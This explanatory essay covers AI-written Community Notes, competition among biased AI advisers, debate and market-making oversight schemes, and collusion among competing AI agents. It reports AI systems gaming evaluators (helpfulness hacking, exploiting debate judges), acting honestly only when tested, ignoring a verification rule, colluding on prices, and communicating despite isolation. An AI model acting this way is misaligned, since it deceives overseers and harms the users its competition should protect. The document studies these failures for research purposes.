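A writer's best strategy is to find wording that both sides accept. This rewards neutral language and good sources, but it would also reward a false claim that both sides find plausible. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI systems write notes while people keep doing all the rating. The researchers warn that AI writers trained to get high scores might learn to produce polished, well-sourced notes that are wrong, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking".

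### How an AI writer earns its place

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's owner, SpaceXAI, explain how a new writer qualifies. X checks the writer's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. Another model predicts whether people will find each note helpful, and most of the notes must avoid the very lowest scores. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published a note for rating, and 19 were still active in June 2026.

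Writers don't earn money from X for good notes. They earn the right to submit more of them, according to their hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

The calculation covers 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. At those limits, the first would produce a net total of about 5 helpful notes a day and the second about 100, so this doubling of the hit rate increases a writer's influence about twentyfold. The same formula would give the average human writer a hit rate of about 1.4%, though human writers don't face this quota.

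Such a steep reward discourages careless notes and saves the raters' time. It also discourages notes that are needed but unlikely to win agreement. If a writer submits 400 notes with a hit rate of 20% and adds 100 more on contentious posts, where its hit rate is 10%, its overall rate falls to 18% and it loses part of its quota.

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which predicts people's ratings at almost every step. One model selects posts that are likely to get a helpful note, two versions of X's Grok model write drafts, and other models reject drafts that people would probably dislike. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Another model compares the note with screenshots of its sources, which does test part of what the note says.

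The Community Writer uses the same public interface and has the same quota as its rivals, and its code is open. But one of its two Grok models was specially trained on Community Notes data. Outside writers may find that advantage hard to match, because X forbids developers from using its interface or content to train frontier models.

### Do people prefer the AI notes?

R Street Institute's study covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of AI notes to the public and 8.9% of human ones. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one shown, compared with 908 for human notes. But AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people wrote about whatever they liked, so part of the difference may come from the choice of posts.

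In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Here the result was reversed, and 13.07% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The AI notes usually came later, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and they got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The scoring penalises notes with few ratings, so this comparison is unfair to the AI.

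The AI notes got better individual ratings. Raters in the political centre scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. By Li and Bakker's fitted formula, this advantage disappears for raters with a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right, and raters further right prefer the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%, a much smaller lead than R Street's figures suggest.

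Raters can tick reasons for their ratings. When comparing notes on the same posts, they praised the AI notes' sources more often, and fewer of their critical ratings called the AI notes biased. They marked notes as incorrect in 24.0% of critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters seem to prefer the AI notes for their sourcing and tone, and there is no sign that they found them more accurate. They also more often said that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

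AI notes have since become much more common. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, and its notes received 22% of all ratings.

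Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026, and in June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human-proposed note. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of helpful notes in September, everyone else wrote 89% as many as the total a year earlier (0.48 × 1.86). That 89% includes notes by other AI writers, so people would be writing at least 11% fewer helpful notes than before. Some may have stopped because an AI had already written a note, and others for unrelated reasons.

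In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which people suggest changes to an AI's draft as well as rating it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that the suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. The AI usually adopted factual corrections and extra context but rarely accepted objections about whether a post needed a note. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

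None of these studies shows whether AI notes are true more often than human notes. Miller and colleagues cite 2024 research that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but X had no AI writers then. An audit could randomly sample notes X has shown to the public, hide who wrote them, and have experts check the claims against original sources. If 97% of human notes and 94% of AI notes were accurate, the audit would need about 750 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

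## What competition can achieve when the AIs know more than the judge

Experts can audit Community Notes because they can compare each note with its sources. On harder questions, AI systems may know things that no available judge can check, which is a serious problem for a design that relies on judges to recognise a good answer. Suppose a competitor in a grant contest finds a security flaw in a software library that the judges admire. The judges will still rate the library highly, so the competitor scores best by rating it highly too, and under blind judging it can't tell them about the flaw.

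Under open judging, a competitor that finds a real flaw can point it out to the judge, but so can a competitor that has made one up. Judges who can't check either claim may stick to what they already believed, or trust whichever system seems to know more. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that evaluators who think an AI knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't.

Researchers have tried two ways to deal with AIs that know more than the judge. One relies on conflicts of interest between the AIs to make honesty profitable, even if the user can't check any single answer. The other has the AIs argue in front of the judge until the question is simple enough for the judge to decide.

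### AIs with different biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a user takes advice from several AIs, none of which fully shares her goals. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Each is built to help patients but also to favour its company's drug.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and half of the patients do better on each. The AIs can tell which drug a patient needs, and the doctor can't. The right drug is worth 0.7 and the wrong one 0.5. Company A's AI counts an extra 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes A, and company B's AI does the same for B.

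If company A's AI were the only adviser, it would recommend A even to patients who need B, because for them it values the right prescription at 0.7 and its own drug at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The doctor would then get 0.6 on average, no better than tossing a coin, while an honest adviser would get her 0.7.

Suppose the doctor tests both AIs and uses the one that gets better results. If both push their own drug and she happens to use company A's AI, company B's AI gets only 0.6, the average benefit to patients. If it switched to honest advice, she would use it instead and it would get 0.85, which is 0.7 for the better treatment plus 0.15 because half of the patients need B. So pushing can't last, but once both are honest, neither gains by changing, since the doctor would use the other one.

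This works because the biases cancel out. The average of the two AIs' utilities (the numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each of them) is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Collina and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let u be the user's utility and U₁ to Uₖ the utilities of the k AIs, all between 0 and 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action the user could take and every state of the world:

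−ε ≤ w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u ≤ ε

In the example, both weights are 1/2, c is −0.15 and ε is zero. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

### The proof

The benchmark is a perfectly aligned AI, one with exactly the user's utility. Its behaviour is the reference behaviour, and u(ref) is the user's expected utility from it. In an equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, and u(eq) is the user's expected utility there. We assume for now that the outcome would be the same whichever AI switched to the reference behaviour.

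1. No AI gains by switching, so Uᵢ(ref) ≤ Uᵢ(eq) for every AI i.
2. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives Σ wᵢUᵢ(ref) ≤ Σ wᵢUᵢ(eq).
3. By the mixture condition, the left side is at least u(ref) − c − ε, and the right side is at most u(eq) − c + ε.
4. Therefore u(eq) ≥ u(ref) − 2ε.

If the outcome does depend on which AI switches, let δ be the most that the probabilities of the outcomes can differ in total. This changes each AI's expected utility by at most δ, so the bound becomes:

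u(eq) ≥ u(ref) − 2ε − δ

The δ is needed for a user who talks to all the AIs, reports her honest estimates as she goes, and then chooses with some randomness, favouring options that look better. The guarantee for this user is weak. With ten options and the randomness set so that she loses at most 0.05 from it, keeping δ to 0.02 requires her final estimates to be within 0.0001 of what she would believe if she knew everything the AIs know. Under the paper's general formula, such a conversation could take about 3 × 10³³ rounds. That is a worst case, and real conversations may settle much sooner.

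The argument doesn't need the δ if the doctor tests every AI and picks one. If she were getting less than u(ref) − 2ε, she would pick any AI that switched to the reference behaviour. The outcome would then be the same whichever AI switched, and the four steps show that one of them would gain by switching. This version resembles the example of the teacher who picks the best AI grader, except that the graders want a prize, whereas the drug companies' AIs care only about what the doctor prescribes, even if she is following another AI's advice.

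Economists had already studied competing persuaders. In a 2022 model by Gradwohl and others, which Collina and colleagues cite, a listener chooses one of several informed speakers, and competition can force the speakers to reveal everything they know. That model assumes each speaker has some chance of sharing the listener's goals exactly, which the mixture condition doesn't require.

Opposing biases aren't enough to help the judge if the AIs ignore each other. In another of the paper's examples, a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor wants a conviction, a defence lawyer wants an acquittal, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the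 judge will still acquit. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, as often as if she had heard neither lawyer and convicted everyone. In equilibrium, when each lawyer takes the other into account, she is always right.

### How close real mixtures come

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AIs come closer to a person's views than the best single AI. In the first test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense. These scores stood in for the person's views. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rewordings of that prompt, and each rewording counted as a separate AI. In the second test, 100 AIs, each given a differently worded prompt, predicted the average human ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset.

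With all 100 AIs, the best mixture's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single AI's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. The MovieLens reduction rose to 75% when the weights didn't have to add up to 1. The typical size of an error was about 31% smaller on ETHICS and 46% smaller on MovieLens, or 50% smaller without that constraint on the weights.

The simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. If the AIs' errors had been independent noise around the right answer, averaging 100 answers would have removed most of the error. The AIs with reworded prompts must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, which the weights in the better mixtures partly offset.

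The third test used OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from real people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best non-negative mixture of models matched each person's answers better than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the match.

These tests measure average error, while the theorem's ε is the largest error across all actions and states. A mixture can be close on average and still far off in the one case where all the AIs share an interest. The "AIs" in the tests also had no goals of their own and weren't competing.

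In separate simulations, five or six AIs with assigned utilities competed for a user. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and usually more. In most cases, adding a second AI to the first greatly improved the user's outcome.

### A bias that every AI shares

Suppose the doctor can also recommend rest, and every AI adds a bonus of 0.3 to the value of any drug, no matter who makes it. A drug is worth 0.6 to every patient. Rest is worth 0.8 to the half with a mild illness and 0.2 to the other half. With honest advice, the doctor would recommend rest for the mild cases and a drug for the others, and get 0.7 on average.

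If every AI recommends a drug for everyone, the doctor gets 0.6 and each AI gets 0.9. The doctor would follow an AI that switched to honest advice, but that AI's utility would fall to 0.85 because it would lose the bonus on half of the patients. So no AI switches, and adding 100 more AIs with the same bonus doesn't change this. The theorem still holds, but it is useless here because the smallest possible ε is 0.15, which guarantees the doctor only 0.4, less than she would get by prescribing drugs without any advice.

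If the AI that the doctor chooses also received a prize of more than 0.05, an AI would gain by giving honest advice, and the shared bias would no longer sustain the bad equilibrium. This favours contests that reward results, but only if the doctor can measure those results.

If each AI's utility were an independent, unbiased estimate of the user's, the errors would tend to cancel out in a large enough market. The paper calculates that with ten actions, 100 possible states and a 5% risk of failure, it would take about 530 AIs for the simple average of their utilities to be within ε = 0.1 of the user's, and about 2,120 for ε = 0.05. But there aren't 530 independent developers, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

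### Commitment, coalitions and measurement

The theorem also assumes that each AI commits to a behaviour before the user responds to it. A company does something like this when it releases a model with fixed weights, but it can replace the model after winning the contract. A model that recognises a test can also give the doctor honest advice during her trial, be chosen because of that advice, and then push drug A.

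In equilibrium, no AI can gain by acting alone, but a group of AIs may still gain by acting together. With the original two drugs, if six AI providers have a stake in A and only one has a stake in B, honest advice gives each provider 0.85. If the doctor instead prescribes A to everyone, the six get 0.9 each and the seventh gets 0.6. The six gain 0.30 in total, enough to compensate the seventh for the 0.25 it loses by keeping quiet. The mixture condition still holds exactly, with half the weight on the seventh AI.

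For questions beyond the judge's knowledge, the most demanding assumption is that the user can measure how much each AI helps her. She needs to see the results of its advice, but she doesn't need to understand the advice. If patients recover 70% of the time with one AI and 60% with another, the doctor needs about 360 patients for each AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A hospital could manage that, but a grant programme has no equivalent of a recovery rate. If its judges rate the allocations themselves, competition can at best give them allocations they rate highly, and it won't reveal the hidden flaw in the library.

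Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. It also assumes that the user draws exactly the right conclusions from what the AIs say, and that the AIs reach an equilibrium, though equilibria can be very hard to compute even in simpler games.

### When one AI serves many people

The first paper has only one user. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), many users with different goals each choose an AI, and the outcome depends on whether an AI can treat them differently.

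If it can, a version of the mixture condition protects every user separately. This version requires each AI provider's utility to be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action. For each user, some mixture of the providers' parts must also come close to that user's utility. If any user were doing badly, some provider could then gain by offering her a better service without changing what it offers anyone else.

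If every user gets the same public model, this protection can fail completely. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two users each have to find the one right option out of 100, which is worth 1, or take a safe option worth 0.05. Provider 1 gains 1/3 if the first user finds the right option and 2/3 if the second user plays safe. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If either public model reveals the answer, both users learn it and each provider earns 1/3. If neither does, both users play safe and each provider earns 2/3. Both providers can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, leaving each user with 0.05. With personalised models, provider 1 would tell the first user the right option and provider 2 would tell the second, so both users would get 1.

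New users don't weaken the guarantee for existing users when models are personalised, but a single new user can break it when the model is public. In the paper's example, adding a second user cuts the first user's utility from 1 to 2/3 because the provider wants to keep the newcomer uninformed. A published set of grant weights is closer to the public model, since everyone gets the same answer.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee for public models that can reveal everything they know. Each provider's utility must be close to a mixture of the *users'* utilities, and every user must have positive weight in at least one provider's mixture. The guarantee is weaker by 2ε times a factor that grows when no provider gives a user much weight.

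The researchers estimated both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The error was 30% to 40% larger under the stronger condition. For political groups, the factor for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst model. Even at 7, that group would lose 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 if ε were 0.05. Adding one or two more models usually reduced the factor greatly.

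### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides who wins. Each debater is rewarded only for winning, so whatever one gains the other loses. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

As in Christiano's tree count, the debaters can narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose a debater gives a false total for 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. If each round splits the disputed total into one total for each half of the numbers, after ten rounds she has a single number to look up and has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

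A claim that a library deserves more money may rest on hundreds of judgments that each seem reasonable, none of which the opponent can show to be false. A debater can also learn which false arguments the judge tends to accept.

Debate could still help a market of competing AIs. Organisers could hold a debate on each question in the sample and have competitors predict the judge's verdict after she had heard both sides. In the opening example, one debater could tell the judge about the security flaw, so competitors that knew about it would have a reason to lower the library's weight.

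### Predicting where the arguments will lead

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, combines the prediction and the arguments in one training process. It uses two models and a human judge:

1. The predictor states what the judge will believe at the end, for example that she will give a claim a probability of 0.1.
2. The arguer makes the argument that would move her belief furthest from that figure.
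3. The predictor sees the argument and makes a new prediction, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing.

The judge's final belief is then used to train the predictor. After training, the developers discard the arguer and use only the predictor.

Suppose the claim is that the library has a serious flaw. The predictor starts at 0.1. The arguer points to a function that accepts unchecked input, which raises the judge's belief to 0.7. It then points out that the programs calling this function check the input first, which lowers her belief to 0.2. Finally it finds one program that doesn't, and her belief rises to 0.9. If no further argument would move her, a well-trained predictor should predict 0.9 from the start.

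Hubinger compares this to a market in which a trader can place a bet and then change the odds by making an argument. If the price is 0.1 and a trader has an argument that would raise it to 0.9, the trader can buy "yes" claims for 10 cents and then make the argument. A stable price therefore means nobody has such an argument left.

The arguer must care only about its current step. An arguer that planned ahead would mislead the judge first and correct itself later, because that moves her further in total. In the example, going straight from 0.1 to 0.9 moves her by 0.8, while the three arguments above move her by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, or 1.8 in total. Hubinger thinks it should be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans, so he counts this requirement as an advantage over debate. The requirement is still demanding, and nobody can verify it just by reading the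 arguments.

Hubinger also accepts that the process could settle on a falsehood if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. To reduce this risk, the arguer could question an earlier copy of itself and expose contradictions. That helps when a lie leads to a contradiction the judge can understand.

A reader of the proposal objected that debate can handle larger problems, because a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while this judge has to reach the right conclusion herself. To be sure of the sum of 1,024 numbers, she would need all 1,023 additions. The arguer could instead quote the predictor's answers for the two halves. She would then have only one addition to check, but she would have to trust two answers she can't verify. That can work for sums, where each claim depends on smaller ones and the smallest are easy to check, but on a question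 about the value of software, two otherwise unsupported claims could support each other.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version without a human judge. One copy of a model gave a probability, another copy argued against it, and the first revised its answer up to nine times. Across five sets of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models. The change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.7 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5.0 for the Llama models.

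Some of these gains may come from having several chances to answer, since the comparison was with the model's first attempt. The experiment also assumed that both copies acted in good faith. It shows that some models benefit from objections, but the model in this experiment forecast only its own belief, while Hubinger's predictor is supposed to forecast a human's considered belief.

### Debates in front of human judges

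Debate has been tested more often with people. The early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate worked better than advice from a single AI when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study without a hidden text found that debate didn't consistently beat letting AI judges answer on their own.

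More recent studies look at judges who start with strong beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues ran their own trial with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and recruited participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement, which was true half the time, and answered questions.

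Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below 50% and guessing at random would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% for the group's final accuracy.

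Another group read the same kind of debate before discussing it with each other. The two groups combined, roughly 220 people, were right 61.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgments.

Even judges this weak could identify an honest competitor over many questions. If one competitor always defends the truth, another always defends a falsehood, and each verdict is right 61.3% of the time independently of the others, the honest one has a 95% chance of winning most of about 50 debates. But a competitor that lies only on the questions where judges are usually fooled would win more debates than one that is always honest.

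Using several judges may help. When the researchers grouped the participants' answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Organisers with a small panel would probably do better to collect separate votes than to hold a meeting.

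Replacing the people with AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the other two 25.8% of the time, while the other two corrected a lone judge with the wrong answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models reversed this pattern, although with three judges the reversal could be chance.

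The debaters in this trial were not trained to win debates, but competitors in a market would have an incentive to train for it. El and Zou's experiments suggest that training for an audience can make a model more misleading. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training through debate. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and found less of it with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback.

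The gap in ability between the AIs and their judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

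## Collusion among the competitors

Twenty entries in a contest may represent fewer than 20 independent opinions. One person may own several of them. Some competitors may have an agreement, for example to skip the expensive research and share the prize. Others may hold back without discussing it, because each has learned that its rivals retaliate against anyone who tries harder. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competitors who aren't colluding may also make the same mistakes because their AI systems learned from similar data.

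Penalties don't prevent shared mistakes, because the mistakes aren't strategic. But in all four cases, the people who rely on the answers benefit less from the competition than the number of entries suggests.

An owner with many entries has the most stable kind of cartel, because no partner can break the agreement. The owner's gain depends on the reward rule. In a lottery, extra entries bring extra tickets. With a single top prize, the owner can spread its guesses across entries. Exact copies have no effect under the mixture reward. In the staked market that Yeung and colleagues propose, the owner must stake money on every entry.

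### Why an outside judge helps

The main reason to expect cartels to fail is that someone outside the group sets the scores. Suppose ten AI graders agree to mark every assignment "good" without reading it, and 80 out of 100 really are good. If the organisers reward graders for agreeing with each other, each cartel member earns the reward on all 100 assignments. A newcomer that marks everything correctly earns it on only 80, because it disagrees with the others about the 20 poor ones. If the organisers instead reward agreement with the teacher, each cartel member earns the reward on 80 assignments and the newcomer earns it on all 100.

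A newcomer breaks up a cartel only if it earns more by staying out. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied a case where agents earned more by joining. Pairs of AI agents checked each other's programming work, under a rule that they could accept it only after reading the complete log of how it was done. The logs never fit into the short messages the agents could send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But the agents earned points for judging the work correctly, which usually meant accepting it, and they came to ignore the rule.

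Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer. While the reward continued, the pair resumed accepting unverified work within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13 of 15 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the reward had stopped, the newcomers never joined in, but the old colluders still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of their verdicts. The collusion was mild because most of the work was fine. Once the agents could send complete logs, the colluders accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

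The argument for judges depends on newcomers being free to enter. If the organisers admit only invited teams, all of them could belong to the cartel. But free entry makes it easier for one person to enter many times, so organisers may want to check identities without limiting who can take part.

The sample of judged questions must also be unpredictable. Otherwise a cartel could answer those questions honestly and agree on false answers to the rest, and a newcomer that answered every question honestly could at best tie the cartel's score.

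Finally, somebody has to be able to do better, which takes a better method, the money to use it, and judges who can recognise the better result, unlike those who didn't know about the security flaw.

### Agreeing to save effort

A cartel can save its members the cost of producing good answers, even if it can't make bad ones score well. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for a $30,000 prize in every round, and careful research costs each team $1,000. Whether they all do the research or all skip it, each has a one in ten chance of winning, which is worth $3,000. If they all skip it, each team saves $1,000 a round, and the organisers pay the same prize for worse answers.

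If research is sure to win against teams that skip it, a team that breaks the agreement gets $29,000 instead of $3,000. The others can retaliate by going back to research, which leaves the defector with $1,000 less per round than it got under the agreement. It would take 26 rounds of retaliation to cancel out the $26,000 gain, so the agreement probably won't last.

But if the judges are noisy and the sample is small, research might raise a team's chance of winning only from 10% to 15%. A team that breaks the agreement then gains $500, which is $1,500 in expected winnings minus the cost of the research. A single round of retaliation costs it twice that gain. Collecting more judgments therefore helps to break up cartels as well as to rank competitors. Outsiders also help to break up cartels, because the others can't retaliate in later rounds against a team that plans to enter only once.

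### Pooling reports for a certain gain

If the organisers pay each competitor according to its own score, competitors can also collude by agreeing on what to report. Suppose one thinks there is a 20% chance that a judge will say yes, and another thinks 80%. Under the quadratic score, 1 − (r − X)², where r is the reported probability and X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, honest reports earn one of them 0.36 and the other 0.96, for a total of 1.32 whatever the judge says. If both report 50%, each earns 0.75, for a total of 1.50. They can split the extra 0.18 however they like, and they take no risk to get it.

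This works for ratings as well as for yes-or-no questions. If n competitors believe p₁ to pₙ, their average belief is m, and the judge's answer is X, then:

total squared error of honest reports = n(m − X)² + sum of (pᵢ − m)²

If everyone reports m, the second term disappears and the first stays the same. The more the competitors disagree, the more they gain. Competitors who believe 40% and 60% gain only 0.02, a ninth as much as the pair above.

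Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events gives competitors who disagree a reason to be dishonest together, even though it makes each of them honest when acting alone.

Pooling leaves the plain average of the submissions unchanged, so it does less damage if the organisers only want that average. Normally, if one competitor's honest reports are much better than the other's, the organisers can tell from the scores after enough questions. When both submit the same numbers, their scores are identical, so the organisers can't tell who is more accurate and keep paying the worse competitor.

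Chun and Shachter also showed that paying each competitor the difference between its score and the group's average doesn't prevent collusion unless the coalition includes everyone. ELF, the lottery that makes honest reporting the best strategy for a single competitor, adjusts the chances of winning in essentially the same way. In a one-question lottery with ten competitors, the pair who believe 20% and 80% would raise their combined chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points if both reported 50%. With a single top prize, partners who share the prize instead do better by submitting very different answers.

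Two competitors who trade one after the other under Hanson's market maker cannot use this trick. Their combined profit depends only on the price before they start and the price when they finish, so their best plan is to move the price to their honest joint estimate, which makes it more accurate.

Other payment rules can prevent pooling. According to *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), no rule that applies the same proper score to each report separately can stop colluders from securing a guaranteed gain, but some other strictly proper rules can. Colluders could still raise their average reward under the 2021 rules, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms that also prevent this.

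### How language models behave in markets

Researchers have mostly studied collusion between language models in markets where the models set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no hint of collusion. They quickly raised prices above the competitive level. Their written plans rarely mentioned price wars, and nearly always as something to avoid. Agents set higher prices when the researchers replaced their plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

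Small differences in the wording of agents' instructions had large effects on their profits. In simulated auctions, agents told that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents told that higher bids win more often made 0.6%.

Collusion is much easier to sustain in these markets than in the prize contest above. In the four-seller market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the others can earn 0.34 for one round, but two rounds of price war are enough to cancel its gain, compared with 26 rounds of retaliation in the contest. Collusion also increases the sellers' total profit at their customers' expense, while the contest's prize is fixed.

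Adding competitors can reduce collusion, but not reliably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), prices rose 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms choose how much to produce, five firms run by GPT-4 still kept prices above the competitive level.

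Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, mixing models made no significant difference, though adding Gemini made markets more collusive and adding Claude made them less so. Only markets with one seller of each kind were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

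Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Differences in the sellers' goals or data lowered prices more, to 10% above the competitive level when one seller pursued only immediate profit and to 7% above it when one had less data about past prices.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers traded with five AI buyers. The sellers coordinated more when they could message each other. With messaging, the average trade price was 90.5, close to the competitive price of 90, and it fell to 86.2 when the sellers knew that an overseer was reading the messages. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, the price was about 96, with or without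 the overseer. Competitors in a contest are also under pressure to earn money, and their builders will tune them to do so. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with prompts optimised for profit learned steadier collusion, which carried over to markets they hadn't seen.

Organisers can't rely on isolating the agents to prevent collusion. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other during an evaluation. Agents may also collude without communicating directly, as the language models in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did when they divided up markets for several products. In a staked market, one competitor might trade only on compilers and another only on wallets, each leaving the other's prices alone. Each price would then reflect a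 single opinion until an outsider with money to trade noticed a mistake.

These experiments show that language models can learn to collude without being asked to, but none of them paid the models for matching a judge. Researchers could run a closer test by offering ten agents a fixed prize in each round, charging them for careful answers, and scoring them on a hidden sample. They could then see whether the agents put in less effort over many rounds, and whether an eleventh agent that joins late restores it.

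### The same mistakes without any agreement

Each additional honest competitor adds less if its errors are correlated with the others', as with the AI traders in a staked market. By the same formula, 20 competitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent ones. Adding 20 more of the same kind would raise this only to 1.95. Adding one competitor with equally large but independent errors instead would raise it to 2.9, provided its answers got about a third of the weight. An organiser should therefore care much more about attracting a different kind of competitor than about attracting many.

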